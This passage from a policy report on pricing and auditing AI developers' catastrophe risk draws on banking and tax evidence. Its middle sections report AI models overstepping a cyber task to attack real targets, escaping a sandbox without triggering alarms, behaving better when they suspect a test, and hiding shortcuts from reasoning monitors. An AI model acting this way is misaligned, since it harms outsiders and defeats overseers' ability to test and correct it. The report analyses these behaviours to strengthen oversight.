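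The factories' average pollution also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from those that had polluted the most. These factories presumably expected the regulator to act on accurate readings, so a similar reform might achieve less where nobody acts on the audits.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeated measurements together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. A government could copy the first two for AI fairly easily by collecting a fee from every developer and using it to pay verifiers that it assigns at random. The main obstacle is the number of qualified verifiers. With only a handful, a developer would soon know them all, and their staff might hope to work for that developer one day.

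### What a public agency could check again

Repeating the measurements is harder for AI risk than for smoke from a chimney, because nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe. A public agency can still repeat many of the tests that go into the estimate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left the model's internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time, and the model's cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

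The institute published this on August 4. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records of those runs when it released its risk report later that month, so a public tester had evidence about the model that the developer had not used. Public testers also need supervision, since the institute's own test affected outsiders.

A second team can check a result such as misbehavior in nine of 43 runs. If a verifier repeated the test and reported none in 43 runs, the regulator should be suspicious, because a model that misbehaves in 21% of runs would produce that result less than once in 20,000 repeats of the test. The regulator could use the same method to check how often a model's filters fail, or whether they were running at all.

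A second team cannot test an estimate of how many terrorist groups will attempt an attack, or of the chance that an attack nobody has ever completed would succeed. Since those figures do not depend on which developer is paying, the regulator could set them itself for every company. Verifiers would then supply only the figures that differ between models, and another team can test most of those figures.

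## How firms push down their own risk estimates

A developer can lower its own risk estimate without lying, because it chooses which tests to run, which scenarios to include, and which numbers to use where the evidence allows several. A second team can therefore repeat all of the developer's tests and still arrive at an estimate that is too low.

### Lowering an estimate without lying

The simplest way for a developer to lower its risk estimate is to leave out scenarios. An official list of scenarios makes this harder, but the developer can still read a listed scenario narrowly, for example by counting only attacks that its model carries out from start to finish.

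Choosing favourable inputs can lower the estimate more. Suppose a risk model multiplies six factors, and the evidence on each is so vague that a figure 20% below the best guess looks reasonable. If the developer uses the lower figure for all six, the estimate falls by 74%, and a $10 million charge becomes $2.6 million. A developer can also overestimate what attackers could do without its model, which lowers the estimate of how much risk the model adds.

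Even a measured result can be reported accurately in two ways. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in 16% of all runs. A developer would rather report 16%, but 45% is more relevant to an attacker who knows how to get past the refusals.

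A developer can also test less hard than an attacker would. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a tester who gives it one attempt will probably see it fail. An attacker who lets it try 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success.

A developer can also lower its risk estimate by stopping its tests when the results look good. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If the developer fixes a fault in the test after each failure and tries again, the model has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five tries. Each fix may improve the test, but the result is still biased because the developer looks less hard for faults after the model passes.

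If rules apply only above a risk threshold, a developer can avoid them by splitting one model into several less risky ones. For example, if the government exempts models with a risk below 1 in 100,000 from a charge, a developer could replace one model at 3 in 100,000 with four specialised models at 0.75 in 100,000 each, and owe nothing. Charging the developer for the combined risk of all its models would prevent this.

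A company that operates in several countries can also look for the most lenient authority. In 2011, European regulators reviewed banks' capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, by Mosk, Ongena and colleagues, found that banks responded by reporting more capital without a matching increase in equity and without becoming less risky. They did this much more in some countries than in others, which suggests that some national authorities were lenient with their own banks.

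### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banking provides the best evidence of how much such choices matter. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, which banks find expensive. The 1988 Basel I agreement required the same amount of capital for every loan in a broad category, so banks had a reason to pick the riskiest loans in each category, which earned more interest. From 2007, Basel II let banks estimate each borrower's chance of default and required more capital for riskier borrowers. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares this requirement to the principle "He who pollutes should be taxed".

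In Germany, 45 mostly large banks adopted the new system, and supervisors approved their models for one group of loans at a time. For several years, therefore, the same bank estimated default risk both for loans where the estimate determined its capital and for loans where it did not. Some companies borrowed from two of these banks and had one loan under each system. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year. Behn and colleagues found that, for the same company in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they determined capital.

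| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate determines capital | Estimate does not |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans in the first column, an increase of 76%. They charged higher interest on the loans they rated safer, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk.

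The bias in the banks' estimates came mainly from new loans. When an existing loan moved to the new system, the bank's estimate for it did not change significantly. A sudden drop would have attracted the supervisors' attention. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Perhaps banks making new loans ignored bad signs that a supervisor could not easily verify, such as doubts about a company's managers. The bank with the most optimistic view of a company may also have offered the best terms and won the loan, which would produce a bias that nobody intended. Developers of AI models whose risk is underestimated would buy up the permits in the same way.

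Supervisors had approved all of these models, and a single bank might have more than 100. Behn and colleagues expect models written by supervisors to be less biased, but doubt that such models would solve the problem. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The banks' approved models were still better than those awaiting approval at predicting which borrowers would default, even though they underestimated the overall default rate. A regulator might likewise trust a developer to rank its own AI models by risk, but not to estimate how large that risk is.

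*Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) found a similar pattern among 15 very large banks that reported to American regulators. The banks often shared large loans, so the researchers could compare several risk estimates for the same borrower. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates, by as much as one percentage point, compared with a median estimate of 0.7%. For a typical loan, this difference could change the figure used to calculate required capital by 33%. The difference was concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less.

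The two studies differ on where the bias is worst. Behn and colleagues found it mainly among the safest borrowers, while Plosser and Santos found it among riskier ones. Both explain their result by the shape of the formula that converts default risk into required capital, so a regulator cannot predict from incentives alone where the bias will be. Not every difference between banks is strategic. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues trace disagreements about the same borrower partly to different models and private information.

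Loans can take years to go bad, but banks find out about trading losses the same day. Banks report a "value at risk", the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. If the figure is accurate, losses should exceed it an average of 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly figures from large American, European and Canadian banks for 2002 to 2013. Losses exceeded value at risk an average of 0.54 times per quarter over the whole period, close to the expected rate, but the average was 0.09 in the years before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009.

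Falling markets explain part of that rise, but a bank's own finances mattered too. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, its losses exceeded its reported figure 1.17 more times during the quarter. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most need reliable estimates.

Begley and colleagues found evidence that bad models alone do not explain why weak banks underestimated their risk. Regulators become stricter once a bank has five breaches in a year. Banks just over that line had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. A bank's models are unlikely to get much worse between the fourth breach and the fifth, but its incentives change, because it has already incurred much of the penalty and has less to lose from another breach. Sizova, using a larger data set,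 also found that banks under-report their trading risk.

### A floor under the estimate

In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, set minimum values for some of the banks' inputs and a floor under the result. Under this final version of Basel III, a bank's own models cannot reduce its total below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. The equivalent for AI would be

charge = the larger of the developer's estimate and 0.725 × the standard estimate.

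Suppose the standard formula gives $20 million a year for any model at a given capability level, so the floor is $14.5 million. A developer whose true expected loss is $20 million can then save at most $5.5 million a year by understating it.

The floor also reduces the reward for real safety. Suppose another developer's expected loss is $14.5 million, and a safeguard costing $5 million would reduce it to $1 million. Society would be $8.5 million better off, but the floor would keep the developer's charge at $14.5 million, so it would have no financial reason to install the safeguard. A lower floor would reward safety more but leave firms more room to understate their risk. The right level depends on how well the regulator can check firms' estimates. The regulator could also give credit in the standard formula for a few safeguards that are easy to verify.

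A floor does little about AI models that are riskier than the formula assumes. A developer with a true expected loss of $60 million could still pay as little as $14.5 million. Something similar seems to have happened with bank loans in Germany. When regulators calculated required capital, the average loan counted for 49% of its value under the banks' own models, compared with 61.6% for the average loan under the standard formula. If the formula would have treated both groups alike, the banks' models had reduced the requirement to about 80% of the standard figure. A 72.5% floor would not have affected the average loan, even though actual defaults implied a need for 76% more capital.

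Banks have lobbied against the new rules, and some countries have been slow to adopt them. American agencies were still proposing changes to capital requirements for banks in March 2026, according to a post on Columbia Law School's blog.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave better because it recognises a test, whereas running a risk model does not make a bank's borrowers less likely to default. Alignment evaluations test whether a model reliably pursues the goals its developer intended. In a typical one, described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and watched for sabotage of safety research. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that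 it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently because of it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) discusses a separate Anthropic analysis of the model's internal workings as well as its words. In 43% of audit transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape something Mythos 5.2 chose to do, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

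A charge could be far too low if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test 96% of the time during testing, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.2% of runs, and a charge proportional to that rate will be 25 times too low. The testers could count only the runs in which the model suspected nothing, but 1,000 runs would include just 40 of these, and there is a 13% chance that none of the 40 would show misbehaviour. The testers would also have to know when the model was suspicious, and Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding their suspicion.

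A developer can take advantage of this without telling the model to behave, by using unrealistic tests, which are cheaper to build and easier for a model to recognise. The developer can also accept good behaviour as evidence of safety but dismiss bad behaviour because the model thought nothing was real. In the AISI test in which Mythos 5 went beyond its task, the model tried to attack real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. In repeats of the test, it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

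Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5. Their developer should owe less if the reason is better training, but not if the models were only better at recognising the test.

Training can also remove the evidence without removing the behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors check that reasoning for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as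 a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A charge based on the shortcuts acknowledged in a model's written reasoning would have fallen by 61% as well. Google applied its penalty by accident, but a developer that owed money for every worrying sentence would have a constant incentive to train its models not to write them. A regulator that bases a charge on written reasoning should therefore forbid developers from training against it, and check their training records. Even that may not be enough, because models can increasingly reason without writing out the steps. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

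### Finding bias without a record of losses

The 22% to 29% bias in banks' estimates was large enough to matter, but it is small compared with the hundredfold disagreements about AI risk. Banks had years of defaults to fit their models to, and supervisors could compare the estimates with the defaults that followed. AI developers can choose a low figure much more freely, because nobody can show that it is unreasonable.

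Researchers could find the banks' bias because bank losses recur, but a regulator has no similar record of AI catastrophes to count. In 2008, the German data included about 51,000 loans whose risk the banks had estimated with their own models. If 2.5% of those loans default in a year instead of the predicted 1.8%, there are about 360 extra defaults.

The German supervisors do not appear to have noticed the problem, even with all those defaults to look at. Behn and colleagues suggest this was partly because the supervisors assessed models one at a time and did not see the interest rates that banks charged.

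A regulator could use some of the researchers' comparisons without waiting for a catastrophe. It could ask every developer to estimate the risk of the same publicly available model, just as several banks estimated the risk of the same borrower. This would expose a developer whose methods give unusually low figures, but not a bias that all developers share. The regulator could also look for an equivalent of the interest rates, such as the risk figures a developer gives its insurers or uses to plan its own security. If those are higher than the figure used to set its charge, the developer should have to explain the difference.

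## Payment schemes that reward honest estimates

Comparing developers reveals a low estimate only after someone has made it. A government could instead pay for estimates so that honesty is the most profitable choice. Statisticians and economists have designed many such schemes, and the oldest work well for questions such as whether it will rain tomorrow.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability they gave and what then happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if forecasters get the highest expected payment only by reporting what they believe. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) gives a widely used example, the quadratic rule, which pays

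S × [1 − (y − x)²].

Here S is the size of the payment, y is the reported probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose S is $100 and a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of rain. Reporting 30% earns $79 on average, while reporting 10% or 50% earns $75. In general, someone who believes the probability is p but reports y earns S × (y − p)² less on average than if they had reported p.

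That loss almost disappears for very small probabilities. An expert who believes the risk is 1 in 10,000 but reports zero loses S divided by 100 million, which is one cent if S is $1 million.

A developer also has a strong reason to report zero. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or hire a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor hires the hall. An ordinary scoring rule no longer makes honesty the best choice, because the forecaster cares about the mayor's decision as well as the score.

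Suppose a developer owes a charge of L × y, plus a quadratic penalty of S × (y − x)². Its expected cost is

L × y + S × (y − p)² + S × p(1 − p),

which is lowest when y = p − L/(2S). The developer therefore understates its risk by L/(2S). If L is $100 billion, limiting the understatement to 1 in 10,000 requires an S of $500 trillion, about four times the world's yearly economic output. Even then, a developer whose true risk is 1 in 10,000 would report zero.

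A logarithmic rule penalizes very low reports more heavily. The developer's score is a × log(q), where q is the probability it gave to what happened. For small risks, its best report is then about p × a/(a + L), where p is its true risk. If a were $900 billion, the developer would report nine-tenths of its true risk, but after a catastrophe it would owe about $8.4 trillion, which no company could pay.

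Boutilier proposes paying experts enough to cancel their stake in the decision. The mayor can do this by matching the kickback. The simplest equivalent for a developer would be to refund its charge, but then the developer would no longer pay for its risk.

A scoring rule also works only if someone can pay and someone can collect after the event. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, imagines a manager who asks for the chance that the firm will go bankrupt this quarter and promises to pay for accuracy when the quarter ends. Since a bankrupt firm will pay nothing, the answer that earns the most is zero, whatever the risk. Experts paid in this way to estimate the risk of a global catastrophe have the same incentive to answer zero.

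### The Bayesian Truth Serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a method that does not need an outcome, the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for an answer as

log(actual share of respondents who chose it ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares).

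An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. Respondents also receive a score for the accuracy of their predictions, weighted so that everyone's scores add up to zero.

Suppose a regulator asks 100 experts whether a model's yearly risk is above 1 in 10,000, and 40 say yes. Those who say yes predict that 40% of the panel will say yes, and those who say no predict 20%.

| | Yes | No |
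|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 40% | 60% |
| Geometric mean of predictions | 26.4% | 71.3% |
| Score for the answer | 0.42 | −0.17 |
| Score for the prediction | 0 | −0.10 |

The experts who said no lost points, but they had no reason to expect to. If only 20% had said yes, as they predicted, "no" would have scored 0.06 and "yes" −0.14. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who considers the model dangerous will expect more people to call it dangerous than someone who considers it safe would. Each therefore expects their own answer to be more common than the average prediction and to score best.

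### Trout's indemnity programme

Trout would use this method to set the fees for a compulsory government programme that covers disasters no private insurer could. The programme would apply to developers whose models exceed a threshold of "effective compute", which is the number of operations used in training multiplied by a factor for how efficient the algorithms are. They would pay a fee for each training run, based on its effective compute.

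An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. The probabilities would come from a regular, perhaps yearly, survey of independent experts and developers. Respondents would typically estimate how likely a model trained with a given amount of compute is to cause a given disaster within a given time. The agency would pay them according to the truth serum and fix the fee scale until the next survey. Only developers that had answered the last survey could train a new frontier model, and those that had answered several in a row might get a small discount.

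Developers have a reason to give low estimates of risk. Trout suggests either greatly raising the payments for honesty or ignoring each developer's own answer when calculating its fee. Most respondents would be independent experts, so everyone could expect most answers to be honest. The government would heavily fine developers that coordinated their answers and modestly reward whistleblowers. It would also bar participants from polling experts just before the survey, because the scoring relies on participants predicting the answers from their own knowledge.

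The fees would help pay for safety research under a scheme called quadratic financing, in which a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project that receives $4 million from one developer would get nothing extra, but one that receives $1 million from each of four developers would have $16 million in total.

Trout expects the survey to be cheaper than having officials inspect every developer. The survey would also let a company share what its secrets imply about the risk without revealing the secrets themselves.

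### Incentives that remain

A fee based on effective compute has much the same weakness as the American nuclear fees, which operators could lower only by building smaller plants. A developer that spent heavily on safeguards would owe as much as a careless rival that used the same amount of compute. The agency could fix this by asking about each company's models separately.

Developers would then have a reason to exaggerate one another's risks. Suppose 98 respondents put a developer's yearly risk at 1 in 10,000, and a rival says 1 in 10. If the fee is based on the mean, the rival's answer raises it from $10 million to $111 million. The agency could limit this by making "1 in 1,000 or more" the highest option, but that would also prevent respondents who sincerely believe the risk is higher from saying how high.

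Developers as a group would still gain from a low estimate. Trout argues that each would be tempted to break an agreement to keep answers low, because high answers raise rivals' fees. But a few large companies that answer the same survey every year can punish one another for breaking an agreement, and they may not need to communicate to reach one. Developers' own answers would have little effect on a large panel's estimate. If five developers on a panel of 100 all answered zero, each would save about 4%. They could save more by influencing the independent experts, because developers decide how much evidence those experts see.

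Raising payments enough to make honesty worthwhile is more practical here than under a scoring rule. If the agency counted a developer's own answer, the developer could save $100,000 by answering zero instead of 1 in 10,000, which would lower the mean of 100 answers. In the example above, an expert who believed the answer was "yes" would lose 0.59 points by saying "no", so paying about $170,000 per point would cancel that saving. Experts who honestly said "no" would each owe about $47,000, but a flat fee of $50,000 per respondent would cover that, at a cost of $5 million a year.

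Larger payments help only if respondents expect the others to be honest. If everyone chooses the lowest option and predicts that everyone else will, they all score zero. An honest panel also averages zero, so they lose nothing, and the developers among them pay lower fees. Lehmann describes an experiment, using a related method, in which online workers quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more. Workers who received a flat payment were more truthful. The game was unusually easy to exploit because people played it many times and could see what each combination of answers would earn.

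The incentive also weakens when people already know how common each opinion is, according to the summary of Prelec's results in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026). Trout's ban on private polling would not prevent this, because organisations such as the Forecasting Research Institute regularly publish what experts think about AI risk.

The truth serum is meant to reveal what experts believe, but honest experts can still be wrong. The Institute's specialists and sceptics presumably believed their estimates of 20% and 0.12%. The theory also assumes that respondents start from the same view and differ only in what they have since learned, which does not describe that dispute well.

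### Experiments with the truth serum

In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised. The researchers had invented 24 of them.

| Payment | Share of invented items "recognised" |
|---|---|
| Flat chance of a $25 bonus | 20% |
| The same, plus 10 cents for each item recognised | 42% |
| $25 for the top third of truth-serum scores | 14% |
| The same, plus 10 cents for each item recognised | 14% |

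The truth serum removed the effect of the 10 cents. But the researchers had told participants that honest answers would score higher, and this claim may explain most of the result. Lehmann calls making such a claim the "intimidation method" and thinks most experiments on the truth serum really test it. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, 27 people saw what each answer earned but received no explanation. They claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests that the payments have some effect of their own.

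Results for other questions are mixed. Weaver and Prelec asked people to vote on whether everyone in their group should donate $4 to the arts. The share in favour was 44% when the vote was real, 76% when it was hypothetical, and 47% when it was hypothetical but scored with the truth serum. In a similar study by Barrage and Lee, the figures were 40%, 81% and 66%. The method made only women and inexperienced respondents more honest, which is discouraging for a panel of experts.

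Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, asked 877 people how much they agreed with ten statements, such as that some groups of people are inferior to others. They expected the truth serum to make people admit to more unpopular opinions, but average agreement was about 23 points with it and 25 without it. Perhaps participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted, or the researchers misjudged which opinions people were embarrassed to hold. An earlier study, also preregistered, had not found the expected benefit either.

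These experiments involved small sums and mostly private opinions, so they provide little evidence about how a company would respond if an honest answer meant owing millions of dollars. After reviewing more than 25 methods of this kind, Lehmann does not yet recommend using any of them to make policy.

### Scoring forecasters against other forecasters

A simpler method rewards people for giving estimates close to those of a group of good forecasters. In a trial with 1,284 people, Karger and others told some participants that they would earn most by predicting the answers of superforecasters. According to Lehmann, these participants were about as accurate as those paid according to what happened, and more accurate than those paid a flat fee.

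This method gives people little reason to reveal what only they know. Lehmann gives the example of a game that pays two players when they label a picture the same way. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to be paid for writing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Similarly, an engineer who knows about a hidden flaw in a model would earn more by giving the usual risk estimate. The choice of reference group matters too, since experts and superforecasters gave very different answers in the 2022 tournament.

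### Betting on nearer events

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 25 cents suggests a probability of about 25%. Lehmann mentions a market in which psychologists correctly predicted the outcomes of 75% of replications of published experiments. A market on an AI catastrophe would have the same problem as a scoring rule, because buyers would doubt that they could collect their winnings. Some proposed markets avoid this by paying out the final price instead, but then traders can profit from a wrong price as long as it lasts.

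Markets are more promising for observable events, including near misses and single steps of a risk model. In the earlier blackout example, traders could bet on whether an attacker will enter a power company's network, and then on whether one will reach the control systems. They could not usefully bet on the last step, a blackout lasting weeks, because it may never happen. The charge also depends on how much more attackers can achieve with the AI model than without it, and a market cannot settle what they would have achieved without it.

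The market has to be large enough to resist manipulation. In the blackout example, lowering the estimated chance of entering the network from 25% to 20% would reduce the charge from $10 million to $4 million. A developer could push the price down by selling contracts for 20 cents that are worth 25. It would lose an average of 5 cents on each contract but save $6 million on the charge, so it would profit if it had to sell fewer than 120 million contracts. The government could forbid developers to trade, but would have to make sure that nobody traded on their behalf.

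Another method, choice-matching, uses near-term questions to reward honest answers about long-term risk. Each expert gives a long-term risk estimate and also forecasts some events that will soon be settled. The organisers group experts by their long-term estimates, then pay each expert partly for the accuracy of their own near-term forecasts and partly for the accuracy of their group's. An expert who expects people with similar views to forecast best therefore has a reason to give an honest long-term estimate.

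This works only if near-term and long-term beliefs are correlated. A study in Warsaw used choice-matching to ask what residents would pay for solar panels, with spending on reforestation as the second question. Only 54% of people thought that those willing to pay more for one would pay more for the other. The correlation may be weaker for AI risk, because the Institute's specialists and sceptics expected the answer to even their best near-term question to change their minds very little.

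### A choice between fees and liability

A government can also learn what a developer believes about its own risk by letting it choose how to pay. Suppose one developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Each has $20 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The government doesn't know which developer is riskier, so it offers both the same two options.

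| | High fee, no liability | Low fee, liable for the first $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fee | $27 million | $8 million |
| Expected yearly cost at a risk of 1 in 10,000 | $27 million | $10 million |
| Expected yearly cost at a risk of 1 in 1,000 | $27 million | $28 million |

The safer developer chooses the low fee and the riskier one chooses the high fee, so the government learns which developer is safer without a survey or a test. The high fee acts as a default, which a developer can avoid only by backing its claim to be safer with its own money.

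But the riskier developer pays only $27 million for an expected loss of $100 million. If the government raised the high fee to $100 million, that developer would take the low fee instead. To charge the two developers $10 million and $100 million, the government would have to make anyone who chose the low fee liable for

$90 million ÷ (1/1,000 − 1/10,000) = $100 billion,

which is the whole loss. The menu therefore doesn't solve the problem of judgment-proof developers. A risky company with only $2 billion would choose the low fee, at an expected cost of $10 million, and would look as safe as the first developer.

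Pooling makes more money available to victims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that under American nuclear law, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage, the nuclear industry jointly covers about $13 billion more, and the government takes responsibility for the rest. The paper recommends a similar structure for AI and suggests that the government could demand better security or more transparency in return. But pooling weakens the menu, because each developer is liable for less. If five developers shared $13 billion of liability equally, each would have only $2.6 billion at stake, and the government could charge the riskier developer only about $2.3 million more than the safer one.

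### Bonds

The government could instead require a bond, a deposit that the developer forfeits if its model causes a catastrophe. (The catastrophe bonds that AI Frontiers proposes are different because outside investors put up the money.) A bond ensures that a developer can pay the liability it accepts, but it ties up a lot of money. If investors want a return five percentage points higher than the deposit earns, a $20 billion bond costs the developer $1 billion a year, which is 100 times the safer developer's expected loss. The government would also have to keep the deposit for as long as the model could do harm, and that period has no clear end once people have downloaded the model.

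Bonds are more practical for claims that someone can test. A developer that says its filters fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts could deposit $50 million and lose it if independent testers find a higher rate. If the claim is true and the test is reliable, the only significant cost is about $2.5 million a year in lost returns. If the claim is false and testers have an even chance of finding out, the developer would lose $25 million on average, so it would not make the claim just to avoid a $10 million charge.

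## Audit rates and penalties for misreporting

A bond suits a single claim that testers can check, but a risk report contains hundreds of smaller statements about which tests a developer ran and what they showed. A government could treat these reports the way tax authorities treat returns, by auditing them and fining developers who misreport. Economists have a simple formula for how large the fine must be.

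### When honesty pays

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this reasoning to a taxpayer deciding how much income to declare.

Suppose a developer can avoid an amount E of its charge by understating its risk. The regulator audits it with probability a, and an audit detects the understatement with probability d. If that happens, the developer repays E and also pays a penalty of f × E. Understating therefore costs it a × d × (1 + f) × E on average, while honesty costs E. Honesty pays when

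a × d × (1 + f) ≥ 1.

Few companies train the most capable models, so a regulator can audit all of them, which makes the audit rate a equal to 1. Detecting understatements is harder. If audits detect one in five, d is 0.2 and the penalty multiple f must be at least 4, so a developer caught evading $10 million in charges would owe that amount plus a $40 million penalty. The table gives the smallest f at which a developer can't expect to gain by understating.

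| Chance that an audit detects the understatement | Regulator audits every developer | Regulator audits half | Regulator audits one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| 20% | 4 | 9 | 49 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 19 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 9 |

A regulator short of auditors could visit each developer every third year and check all three years' reports. Every report would still be audited, so the audit probability *a* would still be 1, but a developer that misreported would keep the money it saved for longer.

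Large understatements are easier to detect than small ones, so d depends on the size of the understatement. Suppose auditors detect half of the understatements that cut a charge by 90%, but only 5% of those that cut it by 20%. With f at 4, the large understatement costs a developer, on average, two and a half times what it saves, while the small one costs only a quarter of what it saves. Developers would then understate their estimates slightly, much as the German banks did. Deterring the small understatements would require raising f to 19.

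In the formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the total payment. Becker mentions that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. That may or may not be true of AI companies. The formula also assumes that a developer is indifferent to risk and to its reputation, so many companies would probably report honestly at a lower f.

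### The Danish tax experiment

The best evidence on how to raise d comes from Denmark. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) used a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Auditors thoroughly examined the returns of a random half and did not audit the other half. The following year, randomly chosen people in both groups received letters threatening an audit.

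The auditors found that people had failed to declare around 40% of the income that no one else reported to the tax authority, compared with about 0.3% of the income that an employer, bank or other third party also reported. Third parties report nearly all Danish income, so people evaded tax on about 2% of income overall. The earlier audits and the threatening letters both led people to declare more of the income that no one else reported, but neither affected third-party-reported income, where there was almost no evasion to deter.

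The low overall rate is therefore due more to third-party reports than to Danes' honesty. So a developer's accurate reporting of facts that others can see is weak evidence that it reports everything else accurately.

For AI, the nearest equivalent of an employer is a company that rents out computing power. It knows how many chips a developer used and for how long, and its logs can show when a testing job ran. If the logs show five runs of a safety test and the developer's report describes one, the regulator can ask about the other four. Outside testers could send their results to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't leave any out.

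A cloud company's records are less complete than a payslip, because the company may know that a job ran without knowing what the job found, whereas an employer knows a worker's wage exactly. Google trains models in its own data centres, so it is more like a self-employed taxpayer, whose income no employer reports. Some cloud companies have also invested in the developers they serve, so they have a reason to prefer a low charge. A regulator would probably have to require everyone involved to keep the logs, and to punish anyone who deleted them.

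### Facts and judgments

A more basic weakness of the comparison with tax is that income has a true value, so an auditor who finds a hidden bank account can calculate how much tax its owner evaded. If a developer reports a risk of 1 in 10,000 and an auditor thinks it is 1 in 1,000, the auditor's figure is only another estimate and doesn't prove that the developer misreported.

Fining developers for such differences would punish honest ones. Suppose a developer sincerely reports a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of a $100 billion catastrophe and pays $10 million. The auditor's estimate is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. In the last case, the regulator concludes that the developer evaded $90 million and, with f at 4, demands $450 million. Reporting honestly therefore costs the developer an average of $160 million a year. It would pay only $100 million if it reported a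 risk of 1 in 1,000, which it doesn't believe.

Penalties should therefore depend mainly on facts that an auditor can check.

| Part of the report | How to check it | When to penalise the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | Compare the report with computing logs | It left out a test that matters |
| Test results | Read the original records and repeat the test | It misstated or withheld a result that matters |
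| Incidents | Compare the incident log with internal messages and customers' complaints | It failed to log an incident it knew about, or should have |
| Whether safeguards were running | Examine system records | Its statement was wrong |
| Chance that an attacker completes an untried step | Ask for the reasoning and evidence | It hid contrary evidence or didn't believe its own figure |

A strict standard makes sense for the first four rows. The developer controls its own records, so it should pay for a significant error even if the error was unintentional, and pay a higher multiple if it was deliberate. A strict standard also means the regulator doesn't have to prove intent to impose a penalty.

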